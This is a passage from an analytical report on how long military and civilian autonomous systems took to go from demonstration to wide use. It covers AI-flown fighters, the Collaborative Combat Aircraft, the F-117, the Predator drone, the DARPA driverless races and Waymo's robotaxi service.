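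The simulator gave Heron's program the exact position and movement of both aircraft at every moment. A pilot in a real fight has to work these out from radar and eyesight, and can lose sight of the enemy. If two fighters approach head-on at a combined 1,500 feet per second, a sensor reading of the distance between them that arrives a tenth of a second late is off by 150 feet, about three times the length of an F-16. Heron's program was especially good at head-on gun attacks, which depend on this precision. Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because of the risk of collision, so the instructor had little practice against them.

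The next demonstration used a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. DARPA did not publish who won. The software now had to obey the safety rules, and pilots sat in the cockpit ready to take over, which DARPA said they never had to do during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights.

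Those flights were much stronger evidence than the simulator tests because the software had to cope with a real aircraft's handling. They still pitted one drone with a safety crew against one opponent, and both sides expected the fight. The X-62A has since used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet acting as the enemy, a step towards finding an opponent without perfect information.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

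The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and extend their reach. The service announced the idea in 2022 in its "Operational Imperatives", a list of priorities set by its civilian leadership. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*). The two companies' designs first flew in August and October 2025 (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*).

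One of the General Atomics drones crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026. Test flights of the design stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix. In June the Air Force ordered both the General Atomics and Anduril designs into production, four months ahead of schedule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the crash did not affect the decision.

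Anduril's drone fired a missile for the first time in July (D'Urso, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, 2026), and the General Atomics drone did so in November. Both missiles were aimed at digital targets, so the tests showed that the drones could launch a missile safely but not that they could shoot anything down, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Both aircraft are due to take part in an Air Force exercise this month.

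The Air Force's production goals have grown faster than its fleet. In June 2026 it planned to buy more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) by the end of the decade. By September the goal was at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). Meeting both goals would mean buying about 350 more in the two or three years between the deadlines. Congress first has to fund CCA production, which is in the budget request for the first time in fiscal year 2027.

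### What software the drones will carry

The Air Force is buying the aircraft separately from the software that flies their missions. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* says Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply the software in two six-month rounds. The Air Force is due to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the aircraft, and the winner's software must meet the standard for initial operational capability (IOC) by then.

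All the software has to work with a common design that the government owns, so the Air Force can move software from one type of drone to another or replace that software. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software proves useful to its operators. This arrangement should make later improvements easier, but the first version still has to work with both aircraft and with the crewed fighters that accompany them.

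Shield AI, one of the three competitors, bought the AlphaDogfight winner, Heron Systems, in 2021. This doesn't mean the CCA will dogfight. The Air Force calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous", and the software will mainly fly the drone, keep it in position and carry out tasks that a human assigns. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes the Air Force as saying that flights before the missile test checked that "operator commands were executed precisely by the platform", which is a different achievement from beating a pilot.

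| | AlphaDogfight, 2020 | X-62A, 2023 | First CCA software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Simulated F-16 | Modified F-16 with safety pilots | Two types of drone with nobody aboard |
| Task | Win a gunfight alone | Practice dogfights within safety rules | Air superiority alongside crewed fighters |
| Weapon | Simulated gun | None fired | Air-to-air missiles |
| Human role | Opponent | Ready to take over | Assigns tasks and directs the drone |

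The first CCA mission is air superiority, which means defeating enemy aircraft. The drones carry AIM-120 missiles, which can hit targets far beyond visual range, so a drone that launches them from a position a pilot has chosen is useful even if it can't maneuver well in a close fight. The Air Force has not published its IOC standard for the software, so the standard could include some of the skills that the X-62A demonstrated.

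The task is easier than AlphaDogfight in one way, because a human makes many of the tactical decisions. It is harder in others, because the drone has to work with incomplete sensor data, keep its data link while an enemy tries to jam it, and behave predictably enough for pilots to fly next to it. Mechanics must be able to keep dozens of drones ready at once. A forecaster who used the 5–0 score to measure progress towards an uncrewed fighter would have learned little about these requirements.

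### Why the Air Force has moved faster so far

The two programs differ most in the time between the development contract and the first flight.

| Step | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | July 2013 | August 2020 |
| Development contract | August 2018 | April 2024 |
| First flight of the design for production | April 2026 | August and October 2025 |
| First production contract | September 2026 | June 2026 |
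| Expected next stage | First production aircraft in 2029 | In service toward the end of the decade |

The Navy's argument over the mission can account for at most the first five years of delay after the carrier landing. The argument lasted until February 2016, and the Navy took another two and a half years to sign a contract for the tanker. The Air Force avoided a similar argument by giving its first group of drones one main mission and leaving others for later groups. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) reports that the second group is the subject of a separate competition, still at an early stage.

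The MQ-25 had a settled mission in 2018 but still took almost eight years to fly in its final form. The Air Force's drones took 16 and 18 months. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a first flight, because Boeing's own MQ-25 prototype flew about a year after the contract. The Air Force describes its test aircraft as representative of the production version, and Anduril says it built its prototypes with full production tools. If that is right, the Air Force is ahead, but if the production drones need major changes, the program could still lose years between the prototype and the final version, as the MQ-25 did.

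Low cost is probably one reason for the Air Force's speed. Each CCA should cost less than about $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35. The Navy's first three production MQ-25s will cost up to $187 million each, including parts bought in advance for the next three. A service that loses a $30 million drone in a test can carry on, particularly if a second supplier's drone is still flying. But the low price comes with large quantities. Five hundred drones at $30 million each would cost $15 billion, close to the $16.5 billion total that GAO's software figures imply for the MQ-25.

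The Air Force's history is the best evidence that an internal sponsor matters. The service began a combat drone project with DARPA in 1997, and one of the project's two Boeing X-45As became the first drone to release a weapon autonomously in a test. By early 2006 the Air Force had lost interest because it was busy with the armed drones it needed in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Navy carried on alone and built the X-47B. In 2022 the Air Force's leaders made combat drones a priority, and production contracts followed in four years. Better software and cheaper aircraft also helped, so sponsorship was not the only cause. The Air Force also looks slow if the count starts at the X-45A's first flight in 2002, because the lag is then 24 years and no unit is equipped yet.

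The growing threat from China may explain why the Air Force acted in 2022 and not earlier, but it can't explain why one service moved faster than the other. The threat gave both services a reason to want long-range drones, and the Navy arguably had the stronger reason, since Chinese missiles threatened its carriers directly. The Navy knew this in 2016 and still chose the tanker.

Operating from carriers made the Navy's job harder throughout. The aircraft has to withstand catapult launches and sudden stops, each ship needs new equipment before it can operate the drone, and test time aboard is scarce. Even so, GAO traced the latest delays to wiring, vibration monitoring and parts, problems that can affect any new aircraft. The stronger design needed for carrier use may have made some of these problems worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

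The Navy's plan for carrier-based CCA, which Trevithick describes as at a very early stage, may provide a better comparison. Those drones would have the same mission as the Air Force's, face the same threat, and probably have a similar price. If the Navy's leaders support them and they still take much longer to deploy, the most likely reason will be having to operate from a carrier.

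## Stealth aircraft and the Predator drone, two fast cases

The F-117 stealth attack aircraft reached initial operational capability in October 1983, less than six years after the first flight of the test aircraft that proved the idea. The Predator surveillance drone was flying missions over Bosnia in 1995, about a year after it first flew. The Navy's carrier drone has taken more than twice as long as the F-117 and is still not in service.

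Both systems entered service quickly but spread more slowly. The Air Force did not have all 59 of its F-117s until about 1990. The Predator is counted here as widely used once it was flying 21 continuous patrols, the goal set by the Pentagon's requirements council. It reached that level in early 2008.

### From Have Blue to the F-117

Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves that bounce off it. Detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects them. Halving the cross-section shortens the range by only 16 percent, while cutting it a thousandfold shortens the range by 82 percent.

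When DARPA asked aircraft companies in the mid-1970s for ideas to make planes less visible to radar, most offered slight reductions, according to Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham's *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*. Lockheed had a computer program that predicted how flat panels would reflect radar, and used it to design an aircraft whose angled panels reflected most of the waves away from the radar. In a test described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), a visiting officer saw nothing on the radar screen until a crow landed on the model of the aircraft.

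The Air Force saw little value in an attack aircraft that gave up speed and maneuverability to stay hidden, and it wanted to protect the F-16's budget. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's research chief, won its support by agreeing that the money would not come from existing programs. Lockheed then built two small test aircraft under the name Have Blue, and the first flew on 1 December 1977. One made 36 flights and the other 52 before mechanical problems destroyed them, according to Scofield's *1 Dec 1977*. The first crashed in May 1978, but six months later the Air Force still gave Lockheed the contract to develop the F-117.

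The F-117 flew in June 1981 and reached initial operational capability on 26 October 1983, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet*. That was 4.9 years after the contract, which would put it at the edge of the fastest quarter of the programs Antón studied. The F-117 was quick once it had a program, but other programs have been as quick. Its start was more unusual, because the contract came less than a year after the demonstration, whereas Auto GCAS got a program only after nine years.

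The F-117 followed Have Blue quickly because the Air Force started planning it before knowing whether Have Blue would fly. Pioneers of Stealth, a group of program veterans, dates the first design study to April 1977, eight months before Have Blue's first flight. If the demonstration had failed, the Air Force would have wasted a few million dollars on studies.

### Borrowed parts and few reviewers

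Lockheed invented only the features that made the aircraft hard to detect. The engines came from the Navy's F/A-18, the flight-control computers from the F-16, the navigation system from the B-52 and the cabin air system from the C-130 transport. The aircraft's only job was to slip past air defenses and bomb important targets. It gave up much of the ability to defend itself that other combat aircraft need.

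Integration was still hard. Many problems with the borrowed electronics appeared only in flight, and a special team needed about a year and 100 test runs to make the infrared targeting system work. The four airspeed probes on the nose took three years to design because engineers could not coat their tips with radar-absorbing material.

The program also avoided the usual wait for money. *Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz, 2016) reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown agreed to let technical progress, rather than the budget, determine the schedule. William Perry, who had succeeded Currie, chaired a review every two months and made the decisions himself. He told the program manager to report any bureaucratic delay so that he could deal with it personally. A team of six Air Force officers monitored Lockheed.

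Secrecy kept the number of reviewers low, and only special subcommittees in Congress oversaw the program. But it also slowed the work, because each worker needed a security clearance that took several months. Lockheed kept people who were waiting for one in a separate shop, "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed nothing about the program. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, said the clearance problem "held us back".

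Smith, Shulman and Leonard concluded in *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs in the New Acquisition Environment* (1996) that few other programs could or should reproduce all these circumstances. They thought two features could transfer: giving the program office more authority and writing very few performance requirements into the contract. Both depend on trust between the government and the contractor, and the Pentagon had created many of its controls because that trust was missing.

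### What the F-117 program left unfinished

The original plan was to reach initial operational capability (IOC) in four years. After two test aircraft crashed, the schedule slipped by almost a year, and development costs eventually grew by 53 percent. Eight or nine months into flight testing, Lockheed realized it could not complete all 48 of its test plans and still meet an early date. The Air Force agreed to test only the essentials first. Lockheed was still finishing the last reports from the original plans in 1992, nine years after IOC.

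Three F-117s crashed early in the program. One had a mix-up in its pitch and yaw controls, and its pilot survived with a broken leg. The other two pilots became disoriented and died. The Air Force then paid for a system that would level the aircraft when the pilot activated it, and the system reached the fleet in late 1990.

The F-117 therefore had to meet a lower standard for IOC than a conventional program does. Van Atta and colleagues list "no formal IOC," only a first unit with aircraft in 1983. The aircraft did eventually prove effective in the 1991 Gulf War, when F-117s attacked some of the most heavily defended targets in Iraq without a loss.

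### How commanders got the Predator before formal approval

Senior Pentagon and CIA officials pushed for the Predator, though none of the armed services had asked for it. The officials had seen in the 1991 Gulf War how little commanders could find out about the ground ahead of them. They used a new procedure, the Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration (ACTD), in which a company builds a few prototypes from fairly mature technology and commanders try them in real operations. The services then decide whether they want more.

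The procedure reverses the usual order, in which officials write the requirement first. The reversal suited a long-endurance drone because nobody had enough experience with one to know what to require. The program also used an "other transaction" agreement, which let officials waive almost all the normal contracting rules.

General Atomics signed the Predator contract in 1994 and within six months delivered a system for users to try. Commanders were using it over Bosnia in 1995. It could stay up for more than 20 hours and send pictures by satellite to people far beyond the horizon.

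Most of the Predator's design already existed, however. Bonvillian and colleagues trace it to Amber, a drone that DARPA funded and that flew in 1986. The Navy took over Amber in 1987 but gave it little priority, and its maker went bankrupt. General Atomics later acquired the business and sold a simpler version, the Gnat 750. The Predator was a Gnat 750 with a longer body, longer wings and a satellite link. It reached Bosnia nine years after Amber's first flight, and most of that delay came from lack of interest.

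The Pentagon did not commit to buying the Predator until it had analyzed the drone's performance in 1997, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. It tried two other drones, DarkStar and Outrider, in the same kind of demonstration and decided against buying either as planned. GAO counted those decisions as successes for the procedure, because the Pentagon had learned early that the drones were unsuitable. For a forecaster, they show that this fast route often ended without a product.

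Official records make the Predator's deployment look slower than it was. The Pentagon's report to Congress gives no date for initial operational capability (IOC). The nearest equivalent is March 2009, when the Air Force had the "required assets". A study that used that date would record a delay of about 15 years, even though the Predator had been in operations for 14 of those years.

### Arming the Predator

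In 1998 the Predator moved to Big Safari, an Air Force office that has modified aircraft for urgent needs since 1952. Officials waived many of the usual assessments for it. The U.S. Air Force briefing *ISR Innovations and UAV Task Force Directorate* (2008) lists how long each modification to the Predator took. During the 1999 Kosovo war, engineers added a laser designator in 38 days so that a Predator could mark targets for other aircraft. In 2001 they fitted the Hellfire, an existing Army missile, in 61 days.

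The briefing dates the first Hellfire test to 16 January 2001, while most accounts put it in February. On 7 October, a Predator fired one in combat over Afghanistan. The lag from demonstration to combat was eight or nine months, the shortest of any case so far.

Arming the drone was quick because the aircraft, its crews, its satellite link and the missile were all already in use. Other upgrades took longer. Adding a laser-guided bomb took nine months in 2003, and adding a data link to share information with other aircraft took eight months in 2004. These figures presumably count from when someone ordered the work, so they exclude any earlier argument over whether to do it.

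### Losses, reliability and support

Early operational assessments found the Predator deficient in reliability, documentation and pilot training. They did not examine whether it could survive enemy fire, how accurately it located targets or how many people it needed. The contractor's staff kept it running in the field. The Pentagon approved production in August 1997 without further development, and the next year GAO criticized the decision as premature. The Air Force then had to finish developing the drone while commanders were using it and asking for improvements.

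When the Predator became a formal major program in 2006, the rules required 57 documents. The Air Force had completed only 15 of them by the time the program ended in 2010.

By late 2008 the Air Force had received 185 Predators and had about 110 left after accidents, combat losses and other attrition, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The fleet had flown about 440,000 hours, or roughly 5,900 hours for each aircraft lost. Neither an airline nor a fighter force with a pilot in each aircraft could operate at close to that loss rate. The Air Force could accept it because the crews were on the ground and commanders had few other ways to watch a road all night.

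### From five patrols to 31

The best measure of the Predator's spread is the number of continuous patrols, each of which keeps a drone over an area day and night. A patrol normally needs four aircraft, so that some can be in transit or under repair.

| Date | Continuous Predator patrols | Years since first use over Bosnia |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 5 | 9 |
| 2005 | 8 | 10 |
| 2006 | 11 | 11 |
| 2007 | 18 | 12 |
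| May 2008 | 24 | 13 |
| November 2008 | 28 | 13 |
| Late 2009 | 31 | 14 |

Nine years after Bosnia, the Air Force could keep only five patrols going. Some of the early slowness may reflect lower demand, since the long ground wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began in 2001 and 2003. By 2007, demand clearly exceeded supply. The Air Force had planned to reach 21 patrols by October 2009, but in July 2007 it moved the date up a year at the request of Defense Secretary Robert Gates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Changing Goal Line*. In September, Gates asked for 18 patrols by November.

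The Air Force met that request partly by cutting operational testing. It also delayed upgrades, put backup equipment into use, increased training to 160 crews a year and kept experienced crews in place to help teach new ones. The 24th patrol began on 1 May 2008, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator combat air patrols double in 1 year*.

Gates still thought the Pentagon was treating the problem as "business as usual". General Michael Moseley, the head of the Air Force, gave him an "all in" plan for 36 patrols, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Tries to Meet Demand for Predators*. But Air Force officials warned that sending every Predator to the war would badly damage training for future crews.

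These measures show that people and ground equipment were scarce. An uncrewed aircraft still needs crews working in shifts, and by November 2008 more than 1,000 people were flying combat missions from bases in the United States. Aircraft were also scarce. Each patrol needed four, so the 110 surviving Predators were enough for 27 patrols, and the Air Force was flying 28. If it had still had all 185, it would have had enough for 46. Tolerating losses helped get the Predator into service early but probably slowed its later growth.

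Gates's pressure worked. The number of patrols had taken two years to go from five to 11, but it rose from 12 in spring 2007 to 24 a year later. It could grow that fast because the drone had been in use for 12 years and the Air Force already had a production line and instructors.

### Whether slow programs had the same advantages

The F-117 and the Predator both had a powerful sponsor, an urgent purpose, mostly mature parts and leaders who tolerated failure. The two cases are not entirely independent, because Perry was also a senior supporter of the Predator and was defense secretary when it went to Bosnia. His unusual effectiveness may explain some of the success of both programs.

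Van Atta and colleagues studied other programs that tried to move fast, and several had some of these advantages without the others.

| Program | Powerful sponsor | Urgent need | Mature technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-resistant vehicles | From 2007 | Yes | Yes | Years of waiting, then about 25,000 vehicles by the end of 2010 |
| MC-12W surveillance aircraft | From 2008 | Yes | Yes | 17-month wait, then first combat mission 14 months later |
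| Littoral Combat Ship | Head of the Navy | Doubtful | Partly | IOC six and a half years late |
| Future Combat System | Head of the Army | Not immediate | No | Cancelled after more than $10 billion |
| JASSM cruise missile | Pentagon reformers | Moderate | Mostly | Three years late |

The mine-resistant vehicles lacked only a sponsor, yet they took years to reach mass production. Commanders in Iraq began asking for better protection from roadside bombs in 2003, when suitable vehicles already existed. The Marine Corps did not act on a formal request made in February 2005, and in March 2007 the Army and Marines still listed the vehicles as an unfunded need. Gates set up a task force that May, and mass production followed. The MC-12W, a small commercial aircraft fitted with existing sensors, was also delayed until Gates intervened.

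A sponsor's support could not make up for a program's unsettled goals. The head of the Navy wanted the Littoral Combat Ship quickly and set a price of $220 million per ship, but the Navy had not agreed on how much damage the ship should withstand. It based the designs on commercial ferries and later had to strengthen them, which added years and at least doubled the cost. The Army's Future Combat System, a planned network of new vehicles, depended on technology that was not ready.

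Mature technology wasn't enough for JASSM either. Its managers wanted a stealthy missile in half the usual time at half the usual cost, and they set no separate target for reliability. A simulation only had to show that 55 missiles would destroy 17 targets, so good results from some missiles could offset the failure of others. In tests, some engines did not start and some warheads did not explode. The users refused to accept this, although other users had tolerated an unreliable Predator. One likely reason is that a Predator has usually sent back hours of useful video before it breaks down, while a missile that breaks down has achieved nothing.

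Limited ambition separates the fast programs from the slow ones better than sponsorship does. Global Hawk, a larger drone that flies much higher, had the same early sponsors as the Predator and went through the same kind of demonstration. Prototypes were flying over Afghanistan by November 2001. But earlier that year the Air Force had decided to put several advanced sensors on one aircraft, raising the payload from 2,000 to 3,000 pounds. Officials expected the new version to share 80 percent of the old design, but it shared only 10 to 20 percent. The price per aircraft, meant to be $10 million, was close to $100 million by 2009.

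The B-2 stealth bomber took longer than the F-117, 16 years by Coleman's figures, even though it also began in secret and Perry's office oversaw stealth bombers too. It was a much larger aircraft with a far longer range, and its builders could not assemble it mostly from parts of other aircraft.

Fast programs like the F-117 and the Predator are rare. Van Atta and colleagues reviewed about 330 major acquisitions since 1975 and found only 18 that had achieved or attempted unusual speed, mostly in wartime. The true number may be higher, because secret programs are hard to count. The Air Force did not confirm that the F-117 existed until November 1988, five years after the first unit had it. An outside forecaster in 1983 would have believed stealth aircraft were still years away.

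## Driverless vehicles from the DARPA races to city streets

DARPA held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, hoping for trucks that could replace soldiers in supply convoys, but the technology reached taxi passengers first. Waymo, which began as a Google project led by veterans of the races, opened a paid driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, 13 years after the last race. Widespread use, defined here as driverless cars making most taxi and ride-hailing trips in large US cities, has not arrived.

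### The three races

On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles lined up near Barstow, California, to cross 142 miles of desert without a driver or remote control. Two teams withdrew just before the start, so Scientific American counted only 13 attempts. No vehicle finished, and the best covered about seven miles before taking a hairpin turn too fast.

Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a similar course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes. In a report to Congress, DARPA (2006) described the contest as largely a software race, since every vehicle that started was mechanically capable of finishing.

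| Race | Course | Applicants | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 106 | 15 | 0 |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 195 | 23 | 5 |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of closed streets with traffic | 89 | 11 | 6 |

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on a former air base. The driverless cars had to merge, park and wait their turn at intersections among 30 cars driven by professionals. Nearly half the finalists were out by mid-morning, and the cars from Cornell and MIT collided at low speed, according to DARPA. Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, won based on its time and its obedience to California's driving rules, although DARPA has published two different accounts of which car crossed the finish line first.

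Both successful races left out much of ordinary driving. In the desert race, DARPA set the speed for each stretch, and a crew with a remote stop switch followed every vehicle. The 2007 course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and teams received a map of it two days in advance.

DARPA told Congress that the 2005 finishers had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. That was a fair claim about what was possible, but the race gave little evidence of reliability. By the 3/*n* rule used for automatic landing, one clean run of 132 miles shows only that Stanley would probably fail less than once every 44 miles. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 526,000 miles, according to figures in Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* (2016). DARPA also acknowledged that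 military vehicles would have to work close to soldiers on foot and in towns, which nobody had yet shown they could do safely.

### What Congress wanted by 2010 and 2015

DARPA chose driverless vehicles for its prize partly because Congress had already set deadlines for them. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106–398*, the defense law for fiscal year 2001, set a goal that one third of deep-strike aircraft would be uncrewed by 2010 and one third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Remote control was enough to meet the goal, so the vehicles did not have to drive themselves.

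The military missed both targets completely. For the aircraft target, Congress defined the fleet as F-117s, B-2s and at least 30 new uncrewed aircraft that could get through working air defenses. By 2010 the Air Force had retired the F-117 and had 20 B-2s but no such uncrewed aircraft. The Navy's uncrewed X-47B did not fly until February 2011.

Congress's ground target counted only vehicles that the Army bought through the Future Combat System program. In 2002 a National Academies study warned that robot technology might not develop fast enough for the program's schedule. The Pentagon ended the program in June 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. By 2015 the Army had none of the program's crewed combat vehicles, so it had no fleet in which one third of the vehicles could be uncrewed.

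The Army tried to save some of the program's smaller equipment, including a small ground robot. Government Executive's *Report reveals trouble with new Army combat systems* (2010) quotes a test report's finding that none of these systems performed well enough for combat units. In January 2010 the Army also dropped two versions of a larger robotic vehicle, the MULE, one for carrying supplies and one for clearing mines. It told Congress they did not meet its future needs, Malenic reported in Defense Daily. The first brigade was due to get the remaining equipment in about 2015, four years late and without most of the original components, according to Defense Industry Daily's *BCTM/E-IBCT*.

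The goal remained after the program was cancelled. Three years later, in July 2012, the military's ground robot office wrote in RS JPO's *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012) that it was "poised to be the lead" in reaching one third by 2015. The Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, later called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. A forecaster who used the law to predict what the Army would have in 2015 would have been badly wrong, even though the 2005 and 2007 races seemed to show that the technology was on schedule.

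### From ten chosen routes to paid rides

Google started its driverless car project in January 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. Google's founders picked ten routes in California, each about 100 miles long, and asked the team to drive every one without a human taking over. The team finished in 2010. It could retry a route until it succeeded, so this was another demonstration under chosen conditions. The first public driverless service opened ten years later.

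In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in a car from Google's self-driving project. Google's parent company turned the project into Waymo in 2016, and invited passengers began riding in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017. Waymo launched a paid service there in December 2018, but nearly all the cars still had an employee behind the wheel. Waymo took almost two more years to offer the general public rides with no one behind the wheel.

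Waymo took more than 11 years to get from the start of the project to public service, about the same as GAO's average for major weapons programs that have reached initial operational capability. It had no two-year budget process and no military requirements to satisfy, and its parent company could fund it for a decade while it brought in almost no revenue. Despite these advantages, it was no faster than the Pentagon's average, probably because it was attempting something harder than most weapons programs do.

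Growth was slow at first and then fast. Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. A year later it was providing 100,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, and by November 2026 it was providing more than half a million.

### Forecasts by the companies

Company leaders knew more about the technology than anyone else, and most of their public forecasts were still much too early.

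| Forecast | Date made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | September 2012 | Invited riders used them in 2017, with an employee at the wheel |
| Ford: large numbers of driverless cars in ride-hailing by 2021 | August 2016 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | November 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
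| Waymo: enough cars for a million trips a day by 2022 | March 2018 | About a fourteenth of that rate in late 2026 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | April 2019 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in each car |

Bold forecasts are more likely to become famous, so this table of famous forecasts probably overstates the average error. The companies were also trying to attract investors and engineers. Brin's forecast came closest, but only if a ride with an employee ready to take over counts.

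Pessimists made mistakes too. In October 2022, when Argo closed, Bloomberg Businessweek declared in a headline that self-driving cars were "going nowhere" after $100 billion of investment. Waymo was already running a public driverless service in Phoenix, and within four years it had expanded to more than a dozen metropolitan areas.

Cruise shows that a company can quickly lose a driverless taxi service it has already opened to the public. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company never resumed its driverless taxi service. Anyone forecasting in 2016 when driverless taxis would arrive had to allow for several well-funded companies failing before one succeeded.

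### Why rare situations took most of the time

A driverless car spends most of its time following lanes and stopping at lights, and developers could automate much of this within a few years. Each remaining problem is rare, so engineers may not learn about it until a car encounters it.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation that a car can't yet handle, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. The car then meets one every 10,000 miles on average. If engineers fix each kind the first time a test car meets it, they will have fixed about 63 percent of them after 10 million miles of testing and 95 percent after 30 million. Now suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The car still meets one every 10,000 miles on average, but fixing about 63 percent of them takes 100 million miles of testing.

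The two cars would perform equally well in a demonstration, but one would need ten times as much further testing as the other. Google and Waymo took almost ten years, until October 2018, to drive their first 10 million miles on public roads. Simulation speeds up testing by letting engineers replay a strange event with thousands of variations. However, engineers must first encounter or imagine the event, and the fault trees for automatic landing have the same limit.

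Waymo's recalls give examples of such situations. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle, because it misjudged which way the pickup would move. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. All the cars run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, but one update can also correct them all. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. Stopped school buses are unusual on any given mile, but a large fleet encounters them every school day.

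Moving to a new city brings some of these problems back. Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps of lanes, curbs and signals, which employees make by driving the streets first. Road markings, local driving habits and the look of emergency vehicles differ from place to place, and a system trained in Phoenix has little data on driving in snow. The company also needs depots, chargers, cleaners, agreements with police and fire departments, and in some states a new permit.

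Most of the driving skill carries over to new cities. Waymo opened in Atlanta in June 2025, nine months after announcing the service, compared with more than 11 years for its first city. But each new city still takes work, and each type of road can need its own approval. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that only five of the company's 13 operating areas had freeway rides in November 2026. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas.

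### Waymo's safety record and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the year the study used. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

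Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Americans together drive that many miles in about 45 minutes.

In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck him. Neither death seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but both count in the comparison because the human rate also includes deaths that the other driver caused. With two deaths, the mileage needed rises to about 580 million.

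Human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles at the national rate, so the two or more deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars don't show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The comparison is also rough because the national figure counts each death once against the miles of every car on the road, while this calculation counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo car against Waymo's miles alone. The national figure includes rural highways, which have more deaths per mile than the city streets where Waymo mostly operates. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so its early miles are weaker evidence about its current cars.

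Injuries are a better test because they are about 70 times more common than deaths. In Waymo's own analysis of the same miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would injure about 210 people over that distance, so chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. It is still uncertain whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads and conditions.

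Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, and California halted it there a year later despite the company's good injury figures. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too.

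According to Waymo, the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. Regulators acted anyway, because similar incidents had occurred in May and a car among road workers could kill several people. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. By the end of November the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo continues to offer city rides and to test on freeways with an employee at the wheel.

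### Ground robots in armies

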